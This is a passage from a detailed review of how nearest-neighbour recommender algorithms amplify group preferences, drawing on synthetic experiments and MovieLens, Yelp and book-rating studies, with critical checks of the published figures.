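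The pool of candidates, which includes every item with a score above zero, was much less skewed than the lists. In the same example, favoured items made up about 60% of the pool with K = 10 and about half with K = 100, both below the 70% in the user's history. An item needs only one neighbour's support to enter the pool, and when K is large, nearly every item in the catalogue has that. For the selected-only variants, Tsintzou found an evenly split pool at every ratio below 1.

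Longer lists are less skewed because they take in more of the balanced pool of items the user has not chosen. Tsintzou tested lists of 1 to 50 items at a ratio of 0.7, with K = 100 for UserKNN and ItemKNN and K = 10 for the selected-only variants. All four methods amplified the imbalance at every length. The skew falls slowly with length. A top-50 list from UserKNN is still about 88% favoured items, and the share would fall to 70% only if the list included roughly 360 of the 950 unchosen items, far more than an ordinary list holds.

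UserKNN and ItemKNN gave more skewed recommendations than the selected-only variants at every list length in this test. In the earlier test, however, the selected-only variants separated the groups completely at a lower ratio. Both comparisons depend on the K chosen for each method, so neither gives a general ranking.

Position within the list can add to the skew, because people are more likely to accept what they see first. In Tsintzou's example, a user accepts six of ten recommendations. If favoured items fill the top seven places, all six acceptances go to the favoured category, even though the list matches a history of 70% favoured items. The thesis measures this effect by averaging the share of favoured items among the first one, two, three and so on up to ten places. A list with seven favoured items scores 0.94 if they come first, 0.37 if they come last, and 0.7 on average in random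 order. For ratios up to 0.6, the order was random. Between 0.6 and 0.75, favoured items ranked somewhat higher than they would by chance, and above 0.75 the lists contained few other items.

Tsintzou chose the default values of K by accuracy, hiding a fifth of each dataset's choices at a time and counting how many of the hidden items were recommended. UserKNN did best with K near 100 and the selected-only variants with very small K, so Tsintzou set K to 100 for UserKNN and 10 for those variants. ItemKNN was more accurate from K = 200 upwards, but Tsintzou kept it at 100, arguing that dividing by a larger total similarity would make the scores too small to tell items apart. That reason is weak, since the size of the scores does not affect their order. A different K could have changed how skewed ItemKNN looked.

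### A leaning group beside an even one

In this experiment, one group of 500 users favours one of two categories with a preference ratio from 0.5 to 1, while the other 500 choose equally from both. In UserKNN's recommendations, the first group's preference grew faster than it had when paired with a group with opposite tastes, and the second group took on the first group's preference.

Even neighbours add the same amount to both categories, so they dilute a lean without reversing it. Neighbours with the opposite taste push back. For a user whose own history is 60% favoured items, the rest of the membership decides most of what UserKNN recommends:

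| The other users | Favoured category's share of the user's top 10 |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the same lean | about 96% |
| Half have the same lean, half choose evenly | about 80% |
| Half have the same lean, half have the opposite lean | about 58% |

The same user, with the same 50 choices, would get all three lists. The even group's recommendations shift because its members overlap equally with everybody, as the worked calculation showed, so their neighbourhoods are mixed and only one side of each neighbourhood has a preference.

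The selected-only variants shifted the even group's recommendations fully toward the leaning group's preference, although this effect weakened somewhat for ItemKNN at the strongest leans. For the leaning group, selected-only UserKNN produced one-sided lists at weaker leans when K was larger, while selected-only ItemKNN again changed little with K.

ItemKNN hardly moved the even group, as the worked calculation predicts. It reduced the leaning group's preference up to a ratio of 0.7 and amplified it more slowly than UserKNN above that. When the leaning group's preference was strong and K was large, ItemKNN pushed the even group towards the other category, so it can change a group's recommendations even when it protects them from the majority's taste. Tsintzou gives no reason for this push.

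### Unequal group sizes

When the two groups lean in opposite directions, each with a ratio of 0.7, and only their sizes vary, UserKNN reduces the smaller group's lean if that group makes up 30% of the users or less. If it makes up 35% to 50%, UserKNN amplifies both groups' leans, and the larger group's lean grows more. The calculated turning point is also between 30% and 35%.

| Group's share of all users | Own-group members among 100 nearest | Favoured category's share of the top 10 |
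|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | about 25% |
| 30% | 53 | about 58% |
| 35% | 59 | about 70% |
| 50% | 74 | about 95% |

In this range, a group with a 30% share of users gets recommendations that reflect a weaker version of its own preference, while a group with a 20% share gets the majority's preference, with three quarters of its list coming from the category it favours less. A change of only ten percentage points in the group's share could therefore move a service from one outcome to the other, even if nobody's taste changed.

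The selected-only variants also reduced the small group's lean and gave the larger group completely one-sided lists. ItemKNN amplified the lean of both groups at every group size from 5% to 95% of users, and the smaller group's lean most, but it didn't make the larger group's lists completely one-sided. The larger group's amplification weakened when it made up more than 60% of users, and at 95% with small K its recommendations had about the same ratio as its history.

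Jaccard similarity accounts for part of the small group's result. With groups of 200 and 800 people, two items that the small group favours share 1.70 viewers on average, while a pair with one item from each category shares 2.10. But Jaccard similarity divides the shared viewers by the number of people who viewed either item, and the small group's items have audiences of about 38, against 62 for the others. The average similarity is therefore higher within the small group's category (0.0229) than across the two (0.0215), and the small group's items keep enough neighbours from their own category for ItemKNN to recommend them to the people who like them. A similarity measure that favoured large audiences would weaken this effect, so the result applies to ItemKNN with Jaccard similarity and not to item-based methods in general.

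In the short paper, Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas also tested UserKNN on a group that prefers one item category and a group with no preference, varying the size of the first group. The second group picked up the first group's preference when the first group was only 5% of the users, and the first group's own preference was amplified once it reached about 20%. They conclude that a few users with a preference can influence the recommendations more than many users without one. They are right about the direction, but the effect at 5% is small. The scores of a user with no preference then differ by about 4% between the categories, and about 56% of the top 10 comes from the favoured category. The few users with a preference have influence because nobody else in the data has one.

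### Unequal category sizes

Tsintzou also kept the groups equal, held both ratios at 0.7 and varied one category's share of the catalogue from 5% to 95%. UserKNN amplified a group's lean when the group's favoured category made up at most half of the catalogue. The selected-only variants did so below about 60% and ItemKNN below about 80%. Above these limits the lean shrank. Overall, the methods favoured smaller categories more.

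UserKNN can reverse a group's weak lean towards a category because it ranks single items, while a preference ratio describes a whole category. Suppose a group's favoured category holds 650 of the 1,000 items. Each member chooses 35 of those and 15 of the other 350, so a given member has a 5.4% chance of picking each favoured item and a 4.3% chance of picking each of the others. The group still leans towards its category, with a bias of 0.7/0.65, or 1.08. Members of the other group choose 35 of the 350 items and 15 of the 650, which gives chances of 10% and 2.3%. In a neighbourhood drawn about equally from both groups, an item in the smaller category scores about 0.07 and one in the larger about 0.04. UserKNN then fills the first group's list mostly from the category its members like less. Tsintzou saw UserKNN reverse a weak lean when the favoured category held 60% to 70% of the catalogue.

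Once the favoured category exceeds 70% of the catalogue, the group's bias for it drops below 1, because its members choose from it less often than they would at random. The method then continues the data's existing lean away from the category, even though 70% of the group's choices still come from it. A job site with many postings for one kind of work and few for another would regularly have this problem, and comparing raw percentages would not reveal it.

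### What random choices leave out

Tsintzou altered one quantity at a time and drew fresh data for each run, so a change in the recommendations must come from the quantity altered. With real ratings, researchers cannot separate the effect of a group's size from the effect of its taste in this way unless they remove people from the data, which changes other things too.

The only pattern in the data is users' preference for one category. Within a category every item is equally attractive, and all members of a group have the same tastes, so even a perfect recommender could learn only which category a user favours. The most accurate top 10 therefore contains only items from the favoured category, however slight the preference. At a ratio of 0.7, about 1.48% of the items in such a list would be hidden test items, compared with 1.22% for a list that matched the user's 70/30 mix and 1.04% for a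 random list. Across all the ratios Tsintzou tested, the best possible average is about 1.6%, and the four methods scored between 1.4% and 1.6%.

So complete separation of the two groups looks like a fault when judged by bias disparity, but is close to the best available result for accuracy. Real users also have preferences within a genre, and a good recommender could learn these to raise its accuracy without pushing anybody towards either genre as a whole. The synthetic experiments can't show how much of the amplification would remain in such data. They also give everyone about 50 choices, which leaves out the heavy raters who dominate many real datasets.

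### Software settings that change the answer

The rating-based version of UserKNN has settings that Tsintzou's formulas lack. It predicts a person's rating of an item by combining the ratings of similar people, then recommends the items with the highest predictions. Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2024) tested five configurations of it on five synthetic datasets in *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*. They started with 88,552 real book ratings by 6,358 readers, in which a few books have many ratings and most have few. They kept the record of who had rated which book but replaced the ratings with invented ones from 1 to 10.

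In one dataset, the ratings are random. In two others, all readers rate popular books highly in one and poorly in the other. In the last two, the ratings are random except among the 20% of readers with the most ratings, who rate popular books highly in one dataset and poorly in the other. Daniil and colleagues admit that these patterns are extreme and not necessarily realistic.

The configurations differ in three settings. The first is the minimum number of neighbours, one or two, who must have rated a book before the recommender predicts a rating for it. The second is whether it uses only people with a similarity of at least 0 or also those with negative similarity, whose ratings then count in reverse. The third is whether it computes similarity over all the books either person rated or only those both rated. The outcome below is popularity lift, the average percentage by which recommended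 books are more popular than the books already in a person's history. Negative figures mean the recommendations were less popular.

| Who rates popular books how | Similarity ≥ 0, one neighbour | Similarity ≥ 0, two neighbours | Negative allowed, one neighbour | Negative allowed, two neighbours | Negative allowed, common books only, one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | −13 | +65 | −32 | +21 | −36 |
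| Everyone, highly | +632 | +592 | +427 | +448 | +305 |
| Everyone, poorly | −36 | −13 | +187 | +192 | +152 |
| Heavy raters, highly | +165 | +297 | +23 | +97 | +9 |
| Heavy raters, poorly | −16 | +43 | −8 | +58 | −16 |

Requiring a second neighbour raised the lift in nine of the ten comparisons, and with random ratings the lift went from negative to positive. When only one neighbour is required, an obscure book can top the list because a single neighbour gave it a 10. Requiring two removes many such books and leaves the better-known ones.

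Negative similarity had its most striking effect in the dataset where everyone dislikes popular books. The recommender treated a dislike from readers with opposite tastes as a reason to recommend a book, so it recommended the popular books that almost everyone disliked. In the dataset where heavy raters like popular books, using negative similarity cut the lift from 165% to 23%. Calculating similarity only from books both readers had rated cut it further, to 9%, because readers with few ratings then have more influence.

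Two widely used programs, LensKit and Cornac, also differ in these settings. LensKit computes similarity over all items and by default ignores negative similarities, as in the table's first configuration. Cornac always uses common items and allows negative similarities, as in the last. On the dataset where everyone dislikes popular books, a researcher would find that UserKNN recommends books 36% less popular than those in users' own profiles with LensKit's defaults, but 152% more popular with Cornac.

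In the journal version, which has the same title, Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2025) found that the settings also matter for real ratings. On a million MovieLens ratings, with negative similarities allowed, raising the required number of neighbours from one to ten raised the popularity lift from −99.8% to +26%. It also turned the ranking from nearly useless into the best of any UserKNN configuration they tried. In her doctoral thesis, *Bias in book recommendation* (2026), Daniil concludes that researchers should limit any finding about bias to the data and settings they tested.

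The 2024 and 2025 papers tested settings without measuring what different groups of people receive, but their results give reason to expect that this varies with the settings too. If one group's favourites are mostly popular items and another's are mostly obscure, a setting that moves recommendations towards popular items brings the second group's lists closer to the first group's taste. If most of the heavy raters belong to one group, comparing only common items should reduce that group's influence. Neither paper tested these two inferences.

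The three settings play little or no part in Tsintzou's four methods, which limits how far either set of experiments informs the other. Jaccard similarity is never negative. Several neighbours already support the top items in Tsintzou's lists, so requiring at least two would change little. With 0/1 choices, comparing users only on common items would make any two users who share an item look identical. A study that applies "UserKNN" to star ratings may therefore get a different group result from Tsintzou's for reasons unrelated to the groups.

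### Later synthetic datasets

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Tsintzou's group experiments with nearest-neighbour methods. *Flexible Generation of Preference Data for Recommendation Analysis* (Mungari, Coppolillo et al., 2025) introduces HYDRA, a generator that reproduces patterns found in real benchmark data, some of which Tsintzou's design leaves out. Rerunning the group experiments on its output could test whether the thresholds at ratios of 0.6 and 0.8 depend on users choosing items at random within a category.

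*The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) simulates users who each have two separate interests, drawn from topics that include a majority and a minority topic. It studies models that compress each user into a single list of numbers. These models fail when a person's interests point in opposite directions. Nearest-neighbour methods keep the full list of choices, so they don't share this weakness, though a person with two interests may still have neighbours who share only one. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (2026) combines MovieLens with synthetic data to study fairness by gender and age, but the models it names are neural networks.

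*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) simulates job offers for 8,000 people, 40% of them women, whose interest in each offer is independent of gender. The simulation then deletes some of the women's recorded interest in managerial jobs and some of the men's in administrative ones, so the records differ by gender even though the interests do not. Because the two deletions are equally strong, the overall gap between men and women stays small, while the gaps within the two categories are in opposite directions.

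In Tsintzou's data, by contrast, recorded choices match true preferences, so a recommender that reproduces a group's history always reflects what its members want. A recommender that perfectly reproduced the history in the job data would still be wrong about what the women wanted. UserKNN and ItemKNN use only the records, and there appears to be no published test of either method on data like the job data.

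## Tests on real film ratings: gender and genre in MovieLens

Two studies, one from 2018 and one from 2019, ran nearest-neighbour recommenders on the same extract of real film ratings and compared the films men and women had rated with those recommended to them. Both found that user-based recommenders move women towards action films. They seem to conflict on the item-based recommender, ItemKNN, which moved women towards romance in Tsintzou's thesis and towards action in the test by Lin and colleagues. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either test, so any explanation of the difference has to come from the published figures and the software behind them.

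### Who and what is in the extract

Both studies start from MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million film ratings. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) reports that it contains 6,040 users and 3,706 films. Men make up 72% of the users and gave 75% of the ratings.

Tsintzou kept only films labelled action or romance but not both, and only people with at least 90 ratings in the two genres. That left 981 men and 278 women, and Lin and colleagues arrived at the same numbers. These 1,259 people gave 207,002 ratings to 904 films, or about 164 per person. This is 18% of the possible ratings, compared with about 4.5% for the whole release.

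The 90-rating rule kept 23% of the men but only 16% of the women, so women fell from 28% of the full release to 22% of the extract. It probably also removed many people who stick to one genre. To qualify, somebody who watches only romance must have rated a fifth of all the romance films, while somebody who watches both genres equally needs to have rated about a tenth of each.

With 0/1 choices, a one-star film counts as much as a five-star one, so the preference ratio measures which films people watched and rated, whether or not they liked them. The genres are also broad because MovieLens gives many films several labels, so "romance" can include a romantic comedy and "action" a science fiction film.

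Both studies count 468 action films, but the thesis counts 463 romance films and Lin and colleagues' paper counts 436. The thesis's figure appears to be 436 with the last two digits swapped, since its own results fit only the smaller count. Action films received 50.2% of women's ratings. With 436 romance films, action makes up 51.8% of the catalogue, which gives women a bias of 0.97, the value Tsintzou reports. With 463, the bias would be 1.00.

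### Four methods, one set of ratings

Tsintzou kept the default values of K from the synthetic experiments, which were 100 for UserKNN and ItemKNN and 10 for the selected-only variants. The percentages below are the biases reported in the thesis multiplied by action films' 51.8% share of the catalogue.

| | Women's bias for action | Action share, women | Men's bias for action | Action share, men | Men's share minus women's |
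|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in the data | 0.97 | 50% | 1.39 | 72% | 22 points |
| UserKNN | 1.43 | 74% | 1.77 | 92% | 18 points |
| UserKNN, selected-only | 1.15 | 60% | 1.67 | 86% | 27 points |
| ItemKNN | 0.60 | 31% | 1.43 | 74% | 43 points |
| ItemKNN, selected-only | 1.85 | 96% | 1.73 | 90% | −6 points |

All four methods recommended men a larger share of action films than they had watched, though the increase with ItemKNN was very small. The share of action films recommended to women ranged from less than a third to almost all, depending on the method, even though all four used the same ratings.

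UserKNN raised the share of action films by at least 20 percentage points for both men and women, and the gap between them shrank slightly. So a recommender can amplify a group's preference without driving two groups apart, as UserKNN did here with men's preference for action. Women's UserKNN lists were 74% action on average, close to the 72% in an average man's history. This is well below the 99% in the worked example, probably because real women's tastes vary, while the women in the example all had the same tastes.

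ItemKNN barely changed men's action share but cut women's from 50% to 31%, which doubled the gap. Tsintzou describes this as polarising both groups by increasing their existing biases. That description fits women poorly, because their initial bias for romance was only 1.03. ItemKNN turned their even history into a list that is 69% romance. Women's romance ratings may cluster on films that share many viewers. Those films would then be each other's nearest neighbours and score highly for women who have rated several of them. The thesis does not test this explanation.

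The selected-only variant of ItemKNN had the opposite effect, reducing romance from half of women's ratings to 4% of their recommendation lists. With K = 10, only ten of the films a woman has rated count towards each score. Women rated nearly 80 action films each on average, enough to supply ten close matches, so their ratings of as many romance films do not lower an action film's score. Audience size then has a large effect on the scores. An average action film in the extract has about 299 raters and an average romance film about 154. If people picked films at random, two action films with average audiences would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.13, compared with 0.07 for two such romance films.

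This does not explain why women's lists contained even more action than men's, and Tsintzou gives no explanation. A likely reason is that recommenders skip films a person has already rated. The average man has rated about 120 action films, probably including most of the famous ones, but the recommender can still suggest many of those to a woman.

The short paper by Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas gives different figures from the thesis for what it calls UserKNN on the same people. In the short paper, women's bias for action rises to 1.14 and men's to 1.67. The thesis has 1.43 and 1.77 for UserKNN, but 1.15 and 1.67 for the selected-only variant. The short paper's figures for equal-sized groups are just as close to the selected-only results. The short paper does not give K for this test, so a different K could explain the difference, but a swapped label seems more likely. This affects anyone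 who cites the short paper's figure of 0.85 for women's romance bias after UserKNN, because the thesis has 0.54.

### Lin and colleagues' eight recommenders

Lin and colleagues tested the methods in LibRec, a Java recommendation library, on the same people and films. They hid a fifth of each person's ratings, trained on the rest, and repeated this until every rating had been hidden once. They tuned each method for accuracy, measured by nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when hidden films appear in the top ten, and more so the nearer they are to the top. They do not report the values of K they chose, but they say that tuning did not change the pattern of bias.

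Both UserKNN and ItemKNN raised the action share and cut the romance share for men and women. The paper reports action increases of 50% and around 20%, in an order that implies the larger one was for men. That is impossible, because men started at 72% action, and even a list made up entirely of action films would be only a 39% increase. If the figures are swapped, women's lists were about 75% action and men's about 87%, which is roughly what the thesis found for UserKNN.

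The paper also adds up each method's bias disparities for action and romance, ignoring their signs, so that a larger number means more distortion in either direction:

| Recommender | Women | Men | Accuracy (nDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everybody | 2.519 | 0.659 | 0.480 |
| ItemKNN | 2.100 | 0.994 | 0.524 |
| UserKNN | 0.749 | 1.091 | 0.572 |
| BPR | 0.285 | 0.678 | 0.616 |
| RankALS | 0.368 | 0.306 | 0.446 |
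| WRMF | 0.585 | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| BiasedMF | 1.230 | 2.660 | 0.200 |
| SVD++ | 0.803 | 2.364 | 0.167 |

ItemKNN distorted women's lists about twice as much as men's, while UserKNN distorted men's lists more than women's. According to the paper's significance tests, either gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The numbers cannot be group-level disparities, though, even though the paper defines the measure for groups. If a group's action share moves from p to q, its romance share moves equally far the other way, and the sum is:

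|q − p| ÷ p + |q − p| ÷ (1 − p) = |q − p| ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

For women p is 0.502, so even lists made up entirely of action films would give 1/0.502, or 1.99, but the values in the table are 2.100 and 2.519. Lin and colleagues most likely calculated a disparity for each person and then averaged them. A woman whose history is 20% action can reach 5 on her own, which would explain the higher values. The significance tests also need a figure for each person. People with lopsided histories weigh heavily in such an average, so it can't be converted back into the share of action films that women received.

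### Matrix factorisation on the same ratings

The last five methods in the table are matrix factorisation methods. They use the ratings to produce a short list of numbers for each person and each film, and they score a film by how well its list matches the person's. BiasedMF and SVD++ sharply reduced men's action share, left women's about the same, and brought both groups close to an even split. Lin and colleagues consider this fairer to women, who get fewer unwanted action films.

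The accuracy scores weaken that conclusion. BiasedMF and SVD++ scored 0.200 and 0.167, less than half of what a single list of popular films achieves. Both beat random picking, which would score about 0.04 on this extract, but they predict how many stars a person would give a film, not which films the person will watch. An even split is also close to the 52% action share of the catalogue. The two models' lists may be balanced because the models capture little of what distinguishes action viewers from romance viewers, and such lists serve women's tastes no better than men's.

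BPR, which learns to rank films a person has chosen above films the person has not, was more accurate than both UserKNN and ItemKNN. By the summed measure, it also distorted the lists of both men and women less. WRMF came close to ItemKNN in accuracy, and it moved men's lists slightly towards action and women's slightly towards romance. At least on these ratings, high accuracy did not require the distortions that UserKNN and ItemKNN produced.

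Lin and colleagues also tested ten men who had rated no romance films. UserKNN, BPR and WRMF recommended only action films to them, while BiasedMF and SVD++ recommended a mixture. Lin and colleagues considered the all-action lists consistent with the men's tastes. This test reveals little about UserKNN, however, because a method that pushes everybody towards action would also give these men all-action lists. People who had rated only romance would have been a harder test, but the paper describes no such users.

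### Two formulas called ItemKNN

The thesis's ItemKNN and LibRec's ItemKNN shifted women's recommendations in opposite directions, most likely because their scoring formulas differ. Tsintzou's ItemKNN takes a weighted share, while the selected-only variant takes a sum, which favoured films with large audiences in the worked example.

The documentation does not specify which formula LibRec used. LibRec's tutorial lists UserKNN and ItemKNN as suitable for both rating prediction and ranking but gives no formulas. Lin and colleagues ran LibRec through librec-auto, whose *Configuration File* guide refers readers to the source code. Common practice suggests that LibRec summed similarities, which LensKit's *k-NN Collaborative Filtering* describes as the usual design for data without star ratings.

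The results point the same way. Adding up the thesis's disparities as Lin and colleagues did gives the following comparison:

| | Direction for women | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN in Lin and colleagues' test | Towards action | 2.10 | 0.99 |
| ItemKNN in the thesis | Towards romance | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| ItemKNN, selected-only, in the thesis | Towards action | 1.83 | 0.86 |

The sizes are only roughly comparable, because the first row is probably an average over people and the other two are group figures. But the selected-only variant matches LibRec's result in direction, and in both cases the distortion for women is about 2.1 times that for men. LibRec's ItemKNN also has the figure for women closest to that of the most-popular list, as one would expect from a formula that gives higher scores to films with large audiences.

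The match is an inference, and the formula may not account for the whole difference. LibRec offers several similarity measures, including correlation and cosine, and a setting that shrinks similarities. The paper does not specify which of these it used, while Tsintzou used plain Jaccard similarity throughout. A measure that favours widely watched films would also push women's recommendations towards action films.

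The same ambiguity affects UserKNN. Karpus, Raczyńska and Przybylek compared the user-based methods of two libraries on MovieLens 1M in *Things You Might Not Know about the k-Nearest Neighbors Algorithm* (2019), looking for the K that gave the smallest average error in predicted stars. With cosine similarity, the best K was 2,800 in Mahout and 54 in LensKit. They traced the difference to the choice of neighbours. Mahout picks the K most similar people and then drops those who have not rated the film, while LensKit counts only people who have rated it. When they made LensKit choose neighbours in Mahout's way, its best K rose to 250 and its error rose only from 0.763 stars to 0.766.

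Mahout selects neighbours by the same rule as Tsintzou's UserKNN, and LensKit's rule corresponds to the selected-only variant. In the thesis, women's lists were 74% action with the first rule and 60% with the second, though part of that gap may come from the different values of K. Karpus and colleagues did not look at groups, but their result suggests that someone who tunes a recommender for accuracy alone could switch between the two rules without noticing. *Feedback Loop* and similar studies that report only "UserKNN" do not specify which rule they used. For item-based methods, *Evaluating the performance-deviation of itemKNN in RecBole and LensKit* (2024) found that the two libraries' versions perform differently on datasets that include MovieLens 1M.

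### Is the cause the number of men?

Lin and colleagues attribute the push towards action films to the larger number of men, who supply more of the neighbours in UserKNN and more of the ratings behind ItemKNN's similarities. Their paper did not vary the number of men, so it could not test this explanation. Tsintzou tested it by drawing 278 men at random and rerunning the four methods on groups of equal size.

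| Action share of recommendations | Women, with 981 men | Women, with 278 men | Men, with 981 men | Men, with 278 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 74% | 69% | 92% | 90% |
| UserKNN, selected-only | 60% | 55% | 86% | 87% |
| ItemKNN | 31% | 35% | 74% | 78% |
| ItemKNN, selected-only | 96% | 89% | 90% | 74% |

Every method still moved women in the same direction as before. With UserKNN, women's lists were 24 points above their history with all the men present and 19 points above it with equal groups, so removing 703 men cut the shift by about a fifth. Tsintzou concludes that group imbalance does not cause the changes. That fits UserKNN fairly well, but it is too strong for the other user-based method, where equal numbers cut the shift from about 9 points to 5. It also does not fit men's results under the selected-only variant of ItemKNN, which raised their action share from 72% to 90%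 with 981 men but by only a point with 278.

The comparison is confounded because cutting the number of men also shrinks the dataset from 1,259 people to 556. Tsintzou kept K at 100 for UserKNN, so each neighbourhood covers 18% of the people instead of 8%. The thesis also doesn't report how much the results vary between random draws of men.

Even with equal numbers of men and women, the sampled men gave over 70% of their ratings to action films, while the women split theirs evenly between action and romance. Action films therefore received about 61% of all ratings in the balanced data. The average action film had about 1.5 times as many raters as the average romance film, down from 1.9 times in the full extract. The balanced test resembles the synthetic experiment in which one group had a strong preference and the other had none. There, too, UserKNN shifted the second group's recommendations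 toward the first group's preferred genre. On this evidence, the men's strong preference for action films explains most of the effect, and their larger number in the full extract adds to it. Lin and colleagues' explanation correctly points to the men but puts too much weight on their number.

The second experiment supports this reading. It used 211 crime films and 276 science fiction films, with 1,335 men and 259 women. Women were 16% of this sample, a smaller share than in the first experiment, but their tastes were close to the men's. Science fiction received 70% of men's ratings and 67% of women's.

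UserKNN and ItemKNN again increased the share of the more popular genre, but this time the effect was similar for women and men. The summed disparities for UserKNN were 0.818 for women and 0.792 for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For ItemKNN they were 1.137 and 0.898, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When a large majority and a minority have the same preferences, the majority does little to change the minority's recommendations relative to the minority's own history.

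For that experiment, the paper reports 1,594 people with at least 50 ratings each, which would make at least 79,700 ratings, but it gives a total of only 37,897. Either the minimum or the total is wrong, so it is unclear whether these were heavy raters like the people in the action and romance test.

### Occupations with opposite preferences

Because women split evenly between action and romance, the gender test cannot show what happens when two real groups lean in opposite directions, but Tsintzou's occupation comparisons can. The first paired 195 school students, who favoured children's films, with 142 retired people, who favoured war films. The second paired 92 homemakers, who favoured animation, with 142 retired people, who favoured mysteries. Each column below tracks one group's bias for its favoured genre.

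| | Students, children's films | Retired, war | Homemakers, animation | Retired, mystery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in the data | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| UserKNN | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.07 | 1.24 |
| UserKNN, selected-only | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.08 | 1.29 |
| ItemKNN | 1.13 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| ItemKNN, selected-only | 1.63 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.33 |

The bias fell in 14 of the 16 cases. Both user-based methods reduced every group's preference, whereas in the gender test they had increased the men's. Opposite preferences probably partly cancelled out, as they did in the synthetic data. Tsintzou also cut K to 10 for UserKNN and ItemKNN and to 5 for the selected-only variants because these groups are small. This probably contributed too, since smaller values of K usually meant less amplification in the synthetic data.

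The two item-based methods again had opposite effects in the first comparison. ItemKNN moved both students and retired people towards war films, while the selected-only variant moved both towards children's films. Tsintzou attributes this to the sizes of the genres, as there are 249 children's films and only 141 war films, and the war films have more ratings each.

Those counts do not fit the biases in the thesis. They would make children's films 64% of the catalogue, so a student bias of 1.45 would mean that 93% of students' ratings went to children's films. Their bias of 0.67 for war films would add another 24%, for a total of 117%. The shares add up to 100% only if the first genre is about 42% of the catalogue, which matches the 104 animation films from the other comparison set against 141 war films. Tsintzou may have divided by the wrong count or put the wrong genre name on the table.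 A wrong count would not change the bias disparities, because the catalogue share cancels out of them, but either mistake undermines the explanation by genre size.

Tsintzou repeated these comparisons with equal-sized groups, and the results show how much random sampling can matter in a small dataset. For the second comparison, each method used its own random sample of 92 of the 142 retired people, and the samples' bias for mysteries varied from 1.27 to 1.42 before any recommender ran. The selected-only variant of ItemKNN left homemakers' bias for animation almost unchanged, at 1.27, in the full groups but raised it to 1.34 in the equal-sized groups. A difference that small could come from which retired people were in the sample.

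## Tests on restaurant, book and music data

On films, UserKNN and ItemKNN shifted women's recommendations by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions, and the results depended on which formula researchers used under each name. Data on restaurants, books and music can show whether these findings hold elsewhere, but researchers have used each to study a different question. On Yelp, a review site for local businesses, they compared the categories that men and women chose. For books, they tracked the gender of authors rather than readers. For music, they used the gender of both listeners and artists. The book data give the fullest comparison of the two methods.

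### Men and women on Yelp

Mansoury, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation*, used Yelp ratings from 1,355 people who had each rated at least 40 businesses, covering 1,272 businesses with at least 40 ratings each. The 100,409 ratings cover 5.8% of the possible user-business pairs, compared with 18% of user-film pairs in the MovieLens extract. Burke and Mobasher co-wrote both this paper and the film study by Lin and colleagues, and both teams used LibRec, so the Yelp test is not a fully independent check on the film results.

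The neighbourhood methods were UserKNN, ItemKNN and TrustKNN, which also uses Yelp friendships as a sign of trust. Each person got ten recommendations, and Mansoury and colleagues calculated men's and women's bias disparity for the ten categories each group had chosen most often. TrustKNN had the smallest disparity in five of the men's ten categories and six of the women's, and UserKNN or ItemKNN had the smallest in the others. Mansoury and colleagues chart UserKNN and ItemKNN separately but don't rank them.

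They conclude that neighbourhood methods kept to each group's preferences significantly better than the others, including matrix factorisation. The accuracy scores weaken that conclusion. To make the comparison fair, they tuned all the methods in a family to the same nDCG, but that level was about 0.074 for the neighbourhood methods and only 0.023 for the factorisation ones. Random picking on this dataset would score about 0.012, so the factorisation lists were only about twice as good as chance. Lists that inaccurate will miss a group's favourite categories for that reason alone. The comparison left out BiasedMF, SVD++ and two trust-based models because they either recommended nothing from the ten favourite categories or scored below 0.023. It also did not include BPR and WRMF, which did well on films.

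A second measure, average disparity, compares the two groups directly. For each category, it takes the absolute difference between the two groups' changes in item count from data to recommendations, then averages over categories. The printed formula uses numbers of items instead of shares, so it shows a gap even when every list matches its owner's history. Suppose 900 men and 455 women each have 60 ratings, 12 of them for restaurants, and each get ten recommendations, two of them restaurants. The men's restaurant count falls by 9,000 and the women's by 4,550, a difference of 4,450. The team's code may have divided by group totals. Random picking had a lower average disparity than the other methods, so a low value is poor evidence of good recommendations.

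The gender labels are also a weak point. The Yelp data do not include gender, so Mansoury and colleagues ran users' names through an online service that returns a predicted gender, the number of samples behind the prediction and its accuracy, and they relied on the more certain predictions. Wrong labels mix the two groups. Suppose a recommender raises men's share for some category from 70% to 85% and leaves women's at 50%, so the true bias disparities are +0.21 and 0. If one in ten people in each labelled group belongs in the other, the measured share rises from 68% to 81.5% for men and from 52% to 53.5% for women. The disparities become +0.20 and +0.03, so women's share appears to have risen when it has not. The 20-point gap in the original data also shrinks to 16 points. Relying on the more certain predictions reduces these errors but probably removes people whose names are unisex or rare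 in the service's records, and those people may come disproportionately from particular countries or language communities.

### Authors' gender in readers' lists

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018), Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues measured how the mix of male and female authors in a reader's history affects the mix in that reader's recommendations. They did not use the reader's own gender. Each reader counts once, so heavy raters do not dominate the result as they can with a group's preference ratio.

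They used 1.1 million ratings from the reading community BookCrossing and 22.5 million ratings of books on Amazon. They identified authors' gender by matching the name of each book's first author to an international directory of library records, which gave a gender for about 75% of BookCrossing's ratings and 35% of Amazon's. Among these ratings, 45% on BookCrossing and 36% on Amazon were for books by women. They state that women wrote 29.2% of the Library of Congress books with a known author gender, but that figure is the number of books by women divided by the number by men. Their counts give a share of 22.6%, so women's share of ratings in both collections exceeded their share of Library of Congress books by more than they report.

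From each dataset, the researchers drew 1,000 readers who had rated at least five books whose author's gender was known, and used LensKit to produce 50 recommendations for each reader. They ran the test twice, once with star ratings (explicit data) and once with only the record of which books a reader had rated (implicit data).

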